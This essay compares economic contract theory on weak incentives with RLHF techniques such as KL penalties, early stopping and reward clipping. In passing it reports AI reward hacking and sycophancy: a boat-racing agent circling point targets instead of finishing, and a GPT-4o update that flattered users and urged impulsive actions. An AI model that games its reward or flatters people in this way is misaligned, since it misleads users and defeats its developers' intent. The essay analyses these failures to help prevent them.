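# Weak incentives in contract theory and regularized optimization in reward learning

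## Two ways of not pushing a measure too hard

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose work the payer cannot fully observe. A school authority, for example, might tie a teacher's salary to pupils' scores on a standardized test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer collects people's judgements of which answers are better, fits a second program, called a reward model, to those judgements, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. Test scores and reward-model scores both stand in for something that nobody has managed to measure directly, and economists and machine-learning engineers have both found reasons not to push such measures too hard. Lambert (2025) lists economics, philosophy and optimal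 control among the fields from which RLHF grew, in the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But it is less clear than the resemblance suggests whether the economists' reasons apply to the engineers' practices.

### The teacher and the chatbot

The teacher example comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* uses a dispute over school pay to introduce a model of workers with several tasks. Supporters of test-based pay expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and take time away from curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well, so they argued for a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be the best contract, even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to money.

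A footnote describes a rather different case. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Unlike drilling, which moves effort from one useful activity to another, leaking the answers raises the score without any teaching. The argument for flat pay is mainly about drilling, and it is an open question whether a badly trained language model is more like the teacher who drills or the one who leaks answers.

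In the more recent chatbot case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the failure. During reinforcement learning, the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses against a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation tracked this eagerness to please, which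 is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Much as in the teacher's case, something easy to count gained weight and something nobody was counting got worse. OpenAI went back to the older version and promised more testing, including tests for sycophancy. The changes it announced did not include weaker rewards, the equivalent of the teacher's flat salary.

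### The vocabulary

Economists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party who does it the agent. When a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a kitchen, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. In training, the developer corresponds to the principal and the model to the agent, though how well "agent" describes the model is disputed.

Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward rises per unit of measured performance. A teacher who earns 100 dollars for each extra point in the class average faces a stronger incentive than one who earns 10 dollars, whatever their base salaries. Incentives are muted when the principal deliberately makes rewards less sensitive to measured performance than they could be, with a flat salary as the extreme case.

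A policy assigns a probability to each possible response. Asked to name a cat, a policy might answer "Luna" 30% of the time and "Felix" 10% of the time, and training changes these probabilities. The reference policy is the one that training starts from or keeps the new policy close to. It is usually the model before reinforcement learning, for instance one that has learned to imitate well-written answers but has not yet had its own answers scored.

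The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the true value is what the designer wants. If a user asks a chatbot about a doubtful business plan, the proxy reward might be a prediction of whether the user will click thumbs-up, while the true value depends on whether the advice was sound.

Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where true value starts to fall. If a reward model favours length, training may first turn curt replies into complete ones and then pad the complete ones. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized model gets higher scores from the reward model even on held-out prompts, but those scores no longer track what people want.

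In the standard demonstration, as Lambert recounts it, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human preferences, because asking people for ratings throughout training costs too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, then optimized against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

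### Four ways of holding back

Four practices in machine learning look, at least from a distance, like muted incentives.

A KL penalty subtracts more from the reward the further the policy moves from the reference policy. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A coefficient called beta scales the penalty, and a higher beta keeps the model closer to where it began.

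Early stopping ends training while the proxy reward is still rising. The developer can decide when to stop by tracking a measure that training does not directly optimize, such as human ratings of sample answers, or can set a limit in advance.

Quantilization starts from a base distribution of ordinary behaviour, ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the best tenth. This avoids always choosing the highest-scoring action, which may rank first because of a flaw in the proxy.

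Reward clipping sets a maximum and a minimum reward, and replaces any reward outside that range with the nearer limit. If the maximum is one, a video game move that earns 400 points counts the same as a move that earns one point.

Only some of these methods weaken incentives in the economist's sense. Clipping comes closest because, like a cap on commission, it gives no extra reward for performance beyond a limit. A KL penalty leaves the reward for each point of score unchanged but penalizes the behaviour that earns it. Early stopping limits how long the agent has to respond to its incentives, without changing the reward or adding a penalty.

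Engineers also have their own reasons for limiting optimization, which do not involve effort or neglected tasks. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main tool used in practice against overoptimization. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual rationale. Developers build a reward model from samples of some initial policy, so keeping the trained policy near that starting point keeps it where the scores are accurate, but also limits how much it learns. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is less favorable, calling the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty proxy without fixing the proxy. The same paper notes that some recent large training runs omit the penalty, including some that score reasoning by fixed rules. Since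 the KL penalty can be justified without contract theory, the economic argument is useful here only if it adds something to the engineers' account.

### The comparison with contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explicitly connects the design of reward functions to the design of contracts. In economics, the ideal is a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall short of this ideal because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Reward functions for AI systems fall short for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification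 "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They conclude that designers should look for the best incomplete reward, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitasking argument to measurement. A designer who asks a robot to fetch coffee may overlook a second task, which is to avoid harming anyone in the break room. Even a designer who sees that a task has several parts will find some easier to reward than others. In driving, for example, it is reasonably easy to write a reward for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to write one for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Drawing on Holmstrom and Milgrom, they argue that optimizing only the measurable part may make performance on the other part worse. A self-driving car may therefore need deliberately sub-optimal rewards for speed so that the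 much less reliable rewards for cooperative driving can have their full effect. They also argue that in some cases the designer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward entirely.

They also raise an objection to the whole comparison. A human worker has their own interests, and pay brings those interests closer to the employer's. A designer sets an AI system's goal, so the system seems to need no inducement to pursue it. They reply that the system pursues the goal as stated, so there is in effect a conflict of interest wherever the stated reward differs from what people value. But the case for weak pay also depends on the agent having something like a teacher's working day to divide between tasks, and the reply does not establish that an AI system has this.

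Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also name no training practice that would carry out their advice on multitasking, and the obvious way to follow it is not one of the four practices above. The car's designer would lower the weight on speed in the reward function and leave the weight on cooperation alone, whereas a KL penalty or early stopping restrains the pursuit of the whole score, speed and cooperation together. Nor do they check whether the conditions of the economic model hold for a learning system. Weak rewards are a side suggestion for them. They describe their core contribution as showing that law and culture fill the gaps in human contracts, and that AI systems will need some similar support.

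Later writers have mostly assumed the link. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for the close relation between specifying rewards and the principal-agent problem. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models a trained system as a multitask agent with finite effort.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call the 2018 paper "mostly a conceptual framework" and write down a formal version. The reward model is the contract, the language model is the agent, and the inverse of beta is the "reward strength". Their result runs against muting. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer nine times in ten and a neutral one otherwise, but the user prefers neutrality. A reward that accurately reflects the user's preference raises the share of neutral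 answers only to about 23 per cent, because the penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. An exaggerated reward raises it to about 69 per cent. When the reward has a fixed cap, the designer does best to give the full reward to every answer above a threshold and nothing to those below it.

This shows that treating a reward as a contract is not enough reason to recommend a weak one. It does not refute the multitask argument, because Wang and colleagues assume that the designer already has a good measure of what the user wants, and they use the cap to guard against reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well but fails the intended task. The economists' reason for weak pay is that an important quality goes unmeasured, and this assumption rules that out.

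### What would have to be true

We can now ask two questions that evidence could answer: what must be true of an agent, its tasks and its measures for weaker incentives to help, and do those conditions hold for a trained model?

The measure has to miss part of what the principal values, or at least capture that part much less reliably than the rest. Most people would agree that this is true of chatbots, and the GPT-4o episode is one example.

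The measured and unmeasured work must also compete. Economists call two tasks substitutes when, in the wording of *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), effort on one "increases the marginal cost of effort on another", and complements when it lowers that cost. Test drill and open discussion are substitutes if they take time from the same lesson. If practice in reading made discussion easier to teach, the two would be complements, and a bonus for reading scores would help both. For a language model, evidence of substitution would be that stronger pressure on a quality the score measures correctly makes an unscored quality worse. If the harm comes instead from answers that exploit errors in the score, the teacher in Greenville is the better comparison, and weak incentives would need a different defence.

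The case for weak incentives also depends on the agent's own motivation, which is easier to overlook. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without being paid for it, and more generally that people enjoy work up to a point. Without that assumption, a flat salary would produce very little effort. A language model isn't known to enjoy work, but it starts reward training from a reference policy that may already be fairly honest and courteous. Those habits could serve the same purpose as the teacher's unpaid motivation. However, a teacher whose bonus shrinks can return to the neglected lessons, while a smaller reward in training may only preserve the model's existing habits.

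The last condition concerns how the principal responds to better measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that incentives for one activity should be weaker the harder it is to measure the activities competing with it. A developer who followed them would push harder on helpfulness after finding a dependable way to score sycophancy. The engineers' rationale for the KL penalty suggests loosening it after collecting new human judgements of the current model's answers. These judgements make the existing score accurate further from the reference policy, even if they don't measure any new quality. Both kinds of improvement will often happen at the same time, so it is hard to use developers' behaviour as evidence for either account.

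## Why weak pay can be best when part of a job cannot be measured

When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote their 1991 article, the standard explanation for weak incentives was risk. A salesperson's takings depend on effort but also on luck, and a commission makes the salesperson's income swing with both. Someone who dislikes those swings will want higher average pay to put up with them, and the employer has to find the money. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the lecture that accompanied the Nobel prize in economics, gives the best commission for a job with a single task as

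α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where α is the agent's share of each extra dollar of output, r is how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the measure, and c″ is how fast the cost of one more unit of effort rises as the agent works harder. Since r, σ² and c″ are all positive, the rate lies between zero and one and never reaches zero. As the measure gets more precise, the rate approaches one. That is hard to square with working life, where employers pay fixed salaries to plenty of people whose output they could count reasonably well. Holmstrom and Milgrom called this a puzzle, and their way out of it was to give the agent more than one thing to do.

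### The model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, written as a list t = (t₁, t₂, ...). The agent bears a private cost C(t), measured in money, which covers tiredness, boredom and whatever else the agent could have done with the time. This cost can be negative if the agent enjoys the work on balance. The principal receives a benefit B(t) from the efforts.

The principal cannot see the efforts, and may never see the benefit in a form that a contract could refer to. What the principal does see is one or more noisy signals, such as a test score that reflects the teaching of basic skills plus luck. With one signal x, the contract pays

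w = αx + s

where s is a fixed salary and α is the piece rate, the incentive strength of the previous section. A flat salary means α = 0.

The agent values this uncertain income at its average, minus the cost of effort, minus a risk premium of ½rα²σ². The premium rises with the square of the piece rate, so doubling the rate quadruples it. The principal, whom Holmstrom and Milgrom assume to be indifferent to risk, gets the benefit minus the average wage. When we add the two together, the wage cancels, because it only moves money from one party to the other. What remains is the surplus:

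B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

The best contract makes this surplus as large as possible, given that the agent will choose t to suit themselves. The salary then divides the surplus between the parties. The agent's private cost matters even to a selfish principal, because the agent will turn down a job whose pay doesn't cover it.

In the one-task model, the best pay scheme is often not linear in output. James Mirrlees showed that an employer could come arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome with a fixed wage and a severe punishment for very low output. Holmström calls this example extremely unrealistic and explains that such schemes go wrong when workers can watch their own progress. A salesperson who is far below a monthly target on the 28th will hold back sales to get a head start on the next month, and so will one who has already hit the target. Under a constant commission, the next sale always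 earns the same, so the salesperson gains nothing by waiting. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that linear pay is optimal for an agent who continuously adjusts effort in response to progress. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes the proof's assumptions as quite strong and thinks its main value was to draw attention to this kind of gaming.

### Two tasks and one measure

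Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The test measures only basic skills, so the score is x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck.

The teacher adds effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals the pay for it. If C₁ and C₂ are these costs for the two tasks, then C₁ = α and C₂ = 0. With C₂ = 0, the teacher still teaches higher-order thinking as much as they would for its own sake.

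Suppose the principal raises α slightly. The teacher does more of task one, and has to adjust task two so that C₂ stays at zero. If C₁₂ is the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which a unit of task two raises its own marginal cost, each extra unit of t₁ changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. When the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the teacher cuts back on task two. The surplus is at its highest when the value of the extra basic-skills teaching just balances the extra private cost, the lost higher-order teaching and the extra risk. Solving for α gives the article's central formula, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation:

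α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of each effort. The numerator is the value of another unit of measured effort, minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The denominator reflects the standard trade-off between incentives and risk. The bracket C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is larger when the teacher's effort responds less to the piece rate. The teacher then needs a higher rate, and so bears more risk, for the same change in effort. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, or luck doesn't affect test scores, the denominator is one and the best rate equals the numerator.

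Whether two tasks are substitutes here depends on the agent's cost function. If teaching basic skills makes it more tiring to teach curiosity, the formula gives a lower piece rate, even if the two reinforce each other in a pupil's education. The benefit function affects the piece rate only through the marginal values B₁ and B₂.

When C₁₂ is negative, and the tasks are complements, the second term of the numerator changes sign and the best rate goes up.

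For substitutes, the best rate is zero when B₁ = B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ and negative when B₁ is smaller. A negative rate means that the school authority should in principle fine teachers for good test results, even though it values those results. But teachers could avoid the fine by lowering the scores, which takes no effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best rate is zero wherever agents can do this, and that it can be zero even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

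Holmström gives an intuitive reason why incentives should always be at least somewhat weaker when tasks compete for a worker's effort. Suppose an employer can measure quantity perfectly, but customer feedback is a poor measure of the reputation for quality. If the piece rate equals the full value of each unit to the employer, the worker already produces the ideal quantity, so a small cut in the rate loses almost nothing on quantity. But the cut means the worker gives up less pay by spending time on quality, which the employer was getting too little of. An employer can therefore encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for it on the basis of poor evidence or by paying less for the work that competes with it, and only the second is possible when there is no evidence at all.

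### A worked example

Some numbers make it easier to see where the loss comes from. Let the agent's private cost be

C = (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + 0.5·t₁·t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more the agent does of it. The 0.5·t₁·t₂ term makes the tasks substitutes, and the last bracket makes the agent enjoy doing some of each task. The principal measures t₁ exactly and cannot measure t₂, and the agent doesn't mind risk. The benefit is B = t₁ + b·t₂, where b is the value of the unmeasured task relative to the measured one.

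The agent's two conditions are t₁ + 0.5t₂ − 1 = α and t₂ + 0.5t₁ − 1 = 0. Solving them together gives

t₁ = (2 + 4α)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2α)/3

for rates between −0.5 and 1, the range in which neither effort would have to be negative. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of the other kind. The formula's ingredients are B₁ = 1, B₂ = b, C₁₂ = 0.5 and C₂₂ = 1, and the best rate is 1 − 0.5b.

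If the unmeasured task is worth nothing, the rate is 1 and the agent receives the full value of what they produce. At b = 1 the rate is 0.5. At b = 2, when the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, it is zero:

| Piece rate | Measured effort t₁ | Unmeasured effort t₂ | Benefit B | Private cost C | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
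| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Under the full piece rate, measured effort triples but the principal's benefit stays the same, so a principal who looked only at the measure would overrate the scheme. Each extra unit of effort on the first task takes half a unit away from the second, where effort is worth twice as much. The loss in surplus comes entirely from the agent's lower enjoyment of the job. The agent enjoys the job on balance at a flat salary but not at the full rate, so the principal has to pay a total wage 0.67 higher to keep the agent. If someone else paid that increase, the principal would have no reason to prefer any of the three rates.

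For b = 3, the formula gives a rate of −0.5. At that rate the agent drops the measured task (t₁ = 0, t₂ = 1), and the surplus is 3.5, compared with 3.33 under a flat salary. The gain disappears if the agent can fake low output.

Even the best piece rate yields much less surplus than the principal could get by measuring both tasks. If the principal could do that and pay 1 for the first and 2 for the second, the b = 2 agent would supply 0.67 of the measured effort and 2.67 of the other, for a surplus of 4.67. A flat salary yields 2.67 of that. It avoids the harm of rewarding only the measured task, but it doesn't get the agent to do more of the other task than they would choose to do anyway.

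### The builder and the homeowner

In the example, the best rate is zero only when b equals 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted a more robust reason for flat pay, and found one in home remodelling. A late kitchen can make a household miserable, and the homeowner can easily check the completion date. Yet remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Their explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and homeowners mostly can't.

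Let t₁ be the builder's attention to speed, which the homeowner can measure, and t₂ the attention to courtesy, detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. Two assumptions replace the numbers of the worked example. First, the builder can divide attention freely between the two tasks, and the private cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, which makes the tasks perfect substitutes. Second, the unmeasured part is essential, so a job with t₂ = 0 is worth nothing, however fast it is done. The builder also likes to work up to some total amount T, at which one more minute would be neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

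The best linear contract then pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk (Proposition 1 of the article). We can prove this by comparing the surplus from zero, positive and negative rates.

With a fixed wage, the builder works T in total and doesn't mind how that work is split, so the homeowner can ask for the best split. The surplus is the benefit from that split, which is more than zero, minus the cost of T.

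Any bonus for speed, however small, rewards the builder only for time spent on speed, though time spent on care has the same cost to the builder. The builder therefore gives all their attention to speed, and the benefit falls to zero. The builder's cost is no lower than before, because T is the amount of work that minimizes it. If the builder dislikes risk, a risk premium must also be subtracted. The surplus is therefore lower than under the fixed wage.

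With a penalty for speed, the builder spends all of T on care and none on finishing on time. But the homeowner could ask for the same split under the fixed wage without exposing the builder to risk, so the penalty cannot do better.

The proof does not depend on risk, since it also holds when r is zero. The result is far more abrupt than in the worked example, where a rate of 0.1 would have lowered the surplus by less than a hundredth, because the smallest bonus for speed now destroys the entire value of the job. This is because we assume the builder will shift all their time for any difference in pay. Nobody really behaves like this, so it seems best to read Proposition 1 as a limiting case. Holmström describes the case where the principal has a poor measure of quality and tasks are still perfect substitutes. The rates on quantity and quality must then be equal, or the worker will abandon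 one of them, and both must be low, because strong pay for a noisy measure of quality is expensive.

### Employees and independent contractors

The same reasoning may explain why employees tend to face weaker incentives than contractors. Proposition 2 concerns a worker who produces output and also looks after an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers. The output can be measured at least roughly, but the change in the asset's value can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom distinguish employees from contractors by who owns the asset.

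An employee doesn't own the asset, so any piece rate on output draws all of the employee's attention to output and the asset deteriorates, as in the kitchen example. The best employment contract always pays a fixed wage if the work an employee does willingly, sensibly divided between output and care of the asset, is worth at least as much as the most the parties could get from either one alone.

A contractor owns the asset and keeps whatever value it gains. On flat pay, a contractor would put all their effort into maintaining the asset and produce nothing. Whenever contracting is worthwhile, the contractor's pay must therefore rise with output, to balance the strong incentive that ownership already gives them to look after the asset.

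The better arrangement depends on risk. The contractor bears the risk in both output and asset value, and that burden grows with the variances and with the contractor's risk aversion. An employee on a fixed wage bears none of this risk. With no noise, a contractor who received the full value of output would do exactly the right amount of everything, and employment could not match that. If the noise is large enough, employment is the better arrangement.

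Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from American business that fits their theory. In the electronic components industry, where many firms used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein had found that difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. In fast food, a franchise owner paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay. Because firms chose these arrangements themselves, the comparisons show that the pattern exists but not what causes it. Later in the article, Holmstrom and Milgrom offer a different explanation of the sales data, which is that an employer can more easily forbid its own staff to sell other companies' products.

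### Baker's distorted measures

At about the same time, the economist George Baker derived weak incentives without assuming that tasks compete. In his model, the agent learns something about the circumstances before acting, and the measure rewards effort in the wrong circumstances. For example, a repairer paid per visit might find out at the door whether the fault needs ten minutes or a day. The fee is the same either way, although the value of doing the job properly differs. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that their framework covers this case if effort in each circumstance counts as a separate task.

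Gibbons gives a compact version with two activities, a₁ and a₂. A unit of each is worth f₁ and f₂ to the principal and adds g₁ and g₂ to the measure. The agent doesn't mind risk, and the private cost is ½a₁² + ½a₂², which has no cross term, so more of one activity doesn't make the other any harder. At piece rate α the agent chooses a₁ = αg₁ and a₂ = αg₂. The rate that maximizes the surplus is

α = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (|f| / |g|)·cos θ

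where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths is a matter of units. If effort moves the measure ten times as much as it moves value, each point on the measure should earn a tenth as much. The cosine is about alignment. It is one when the measure weighs the activities just as the principal would, and zero when the arrows are at right angles and the measure rewards nothing of value.

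Two cases show how this account differs from the multitask one. Suppose only the first activity has value but the measure counts both equally, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The best rate is 0.5, and the agent spends half their effort on the worthless activity. That activity may be manipulation of the measure, such as opening accounts that no customer asked for. Now suppose both activities have value but the measure misses the second, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The angle between f and g is again 45 degrees, but the best rate is 1. The agent does none of the second activity whatever the rate, so a lower rate would only reduce effort on the first.

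A measure that leaves out something important is therefore not in itself a reason for weak pay. It becomes one when stronger pay for the measured part draws effort away from the missing part. Gibbons acknowledges that this cost function rules out that effect. A measure that rewards something worthless is a reason for weak pay even if effort on one part of the job does not reduce effort on another.

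Baker's later work, from 2000 and 2002, examines what makes a performance measure good. This depends on how the measure and the value each respond when the agent acts differently, not on how closely the two correlate. Gibbons illustrates the difference with a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. They may correlate very well because both rise and fall with the business cycle, which the manager's choices don't affect. But earnings reflect only what managers do for the short run, so a manager whose pay depends on earnings will neglect the long run.

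*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that when tasks are independent and the agent is risk-neutral, the best contract achieves a share cos²θ of the ideal surplus, where θ is the angle of misalignment. That share is a half at 45 degrees, as in both cases above, and a quarter at 60 degrees. If the agent is risk-averse, the share is also multiplied by a second fraction that depends on the noise in the measure.

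Budde also connects the two accounts by working out what happens when the tasks interact. When the measure counts a worthless activity equally with a valuable one and the two are complements, the share rises from a half to three quarters in Budde's numerical example. It rises because the ideal plan would include some of the "worthless" activity to make the valuable one easier. Reversing the sign of the interaction makes the activities substitutes, and the share falls to a third, provided that efforts can't be negative. So the harm from a distorted measure depends on the agent's costs as well as on how the measure differs from the goal.

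### What the result depends on

We can test the conditions for weak pay by changing one assumption at a time in the worked example. The value of the unmeasured task is b = 2 unless the table gives another value.

| Change to the example | Best rate | t₁ and t₂ at that rate | Surplus at rate 0 | Surplus at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.67, 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Agent does nothing without pay | 1 | 1.00, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
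| Tasks independent | 1 | 2.00, 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Tasks complements | 2 | 4.67, 3.33 | 8.00 | 10.67 |
| Unmeasured task worth less (b = 0.5) | 0.75 | 1.67, 0.17 | 1.67 | 2.04 |

**Unpaid effort.** Deleting the term −(t₁ + t₂) from the cost removes the agent's liking for work. At any positive rate of pay, the agent then does only the measured task, so the principal may as well pay in full. Weak pay protects only the effort that the agent is willing to give without incentive pay. Earlier single-task models usually assumed that agents do nothing without such pay, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that this assumption was harmless there because it didn't change the best contract. With several tasks, it changes the best contract completely. In the kitchen example, a builder who did no work without incentive pay would be no use to the homeowner under any contract of this kind.

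If willingness matters this much, a firm might do better to hire for it. Chaigneau (2026) argues that firms should choose managers who care more than the firm does about whatever it measures badly, and can then give them strong incentives for the rest. This would explain why some companies that profess environmental and social aims appoint chief executives who are passionate about those aims but base little of their pay on them. The worked example needs a small change to give a similar result. If the agent there comes to like the second task more, the surplus rises but the best rate stays at zero, because every unit of that task is worth 2 no matter how many the agent supplies. If each extra unit were worth less than the one before, an agent who did plenty of the second task unprompted would leave the principal freer to pay for the first.

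If the cost includes a cross term c·t₁·t₂ and the agent does some of both tasks, the best rate is 1 − c·b, where b is the value of a unit of the unmeasured task. At c = 0 the tasks are independent, and the rate is 1 whatever b is. At c = −0.5 they are complements. If b = 2, the principal should then pay 2 per unit of the measured task, even though that unit is worth only 1, because it brings with it half a unit of the unmeasured task. The more valuable the unmeasured task is, the weaker the incentive should be if the tasks compete, and the stronger it should be if they help each other.

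The builder on a fixed wage is equally happy with any split between speed and care, and the proof assumes that the builder will then do as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom's *Lecture Slides* (2016), from a course at MIT, include the same convention, that an agent who is indifferent between two actions picks whichever is better for the principal. The result here depends heavily on this assumption, though economists often treat it as a technicality. If an indifferent builder chose to rush, a fixed wage would leave the homeowner with a worthless kitchen, and a small penalty for speed would be better than flat pay.

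The worked example doesn't need the convention, because its agent isn't indifferent. On a flat salary, the agent prefers to put 0.67 units of effort into each task, and does so. The principal would rather have all of that effort go to the unmeasured task, which would raise the surplus from 2.67 to 3.11, but has no way to bring this about. An agent who cares how their effort is split is more realistic than an indifferent one, and flat pay is worth less to the principal with such an agent.

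**Importance of the unmeasured task.** At b = 0.5 the best rate is 0.75, so the principal still holds back a little, but the result is far from a fixed wage. Proposition 1 assumes that care is essential, so the question of how much it matters does not arise. Proposition 2 requires that a balance of the two tasks be worth more than the best that either could yield alone. If a shoddy but punctual job is still worth having, and the builder will work much harder for a bonus, the homeowner may do well to offer one.

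Weak pay can be best even when the agent doesn't dislike risk. The worked example assumes no risk aversion, Proposition 1 holds without it, and Baker's distortion appears with risk-neutral agents. In the two-task formula, risk aversion affects only the denominator, so it can shrink the best rate towards zero but can't change its sign. Only the choice between employees and contractors in Proposition 2 depends on risk aversion, and Holmstrom and Milgrom say that other imperfections in measurement could play the same role there.

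When the agent doesn't mind risk, weak pay can be best only if something prevents the employer from selling them the job. If a teacher could pay a fee and keep the full value of the pupils' education, the teacher would balance drill and discussion well. Holmstrom and Milgrom rule this out because nobody observes that value well enough to transfer it to the teacher.

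## What experiments with workers and teachers found

When Holmstrom and Milgrom published their model, the evidence for it came from contracts that firms had already chosen, such as those for sales staff and restaurant managers. Economists have since run experiments that randomly assign who is offered a bonus, and measured both the rewarded and the unrewarded work. In some, the unrewarded work got worse, and in one it clearly improved.

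### What firms' own contracts can tell us

The sales-force studies count against the rival explanation that manufacturers hire their own salespeople because the salespeople need training that would be useless to any other firm. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that such training did not significantly predict who had an in-house sales force, whereas difficulty in measuring sales did. Anderson also found in-house staff more often where the job included a lot of work besides selling, such as promoting new products. An independent representative on commission has little reason to do that work.

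However, districts where sales are hard to measure may differ in other ways. Team selling was one reason sales were hard to measure, and a manufacturer might want a team on its own payroll simply because the members have to work together. Similarly, people who buy a franchise may differ from people who apply to manage a restaurant. An experiment evens out such differences, on average, by assigning pay at random. The comparisons between firms also show only how firms paid people, not whether stronger incentives made anyone neglect customers or equipment.

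### Quantity at the expense of quality

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) looked for that neglect in five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks, alarms and attachments for GPS devices. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of it, and kept no record of who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item and trace each defect to a worker. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

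A session typically lasted three days. On the first day, everyone worked as usual. On the second, a randomly chosen half received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day, the groups swapped. The bonus was about 40% of base pay.

Workers produced 16.2% more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and their defect rate was 72.4% higher. Defects were still rare. On average, workers made 1.2% of the mistakes they could have made on the day without the bonus, and 1.6% on the day with it. The 72.4% comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so Hong and colleagues had to add a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms, and they report that its size does not affect their results. Workers traded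 quality for quantity, as the multitask model predicts, but output net of defects still rose. The loss of quality alone would make the bonus a mistake only if a defect did much more harm than an extra unit did good.

This trade-off appeared only in factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage, where the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. In factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by 3.7% and the defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. That is plausible, but the factories had chosen their own pay systems and the tasks differed, so this comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the sales-force studies.

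In the flat-wage factories, the encouraging letter raised output by about 21% compared with the first day. Across all the factories, the regression showed no increase in defects with the letter. This suggests that workers could work faster without lowering quality, and that quality fell under the bonus because it gave them a reason to let it fall. Some doubt remains because the raw average defect rate rose from 0.9% on the first day to 1.2% with the letter.

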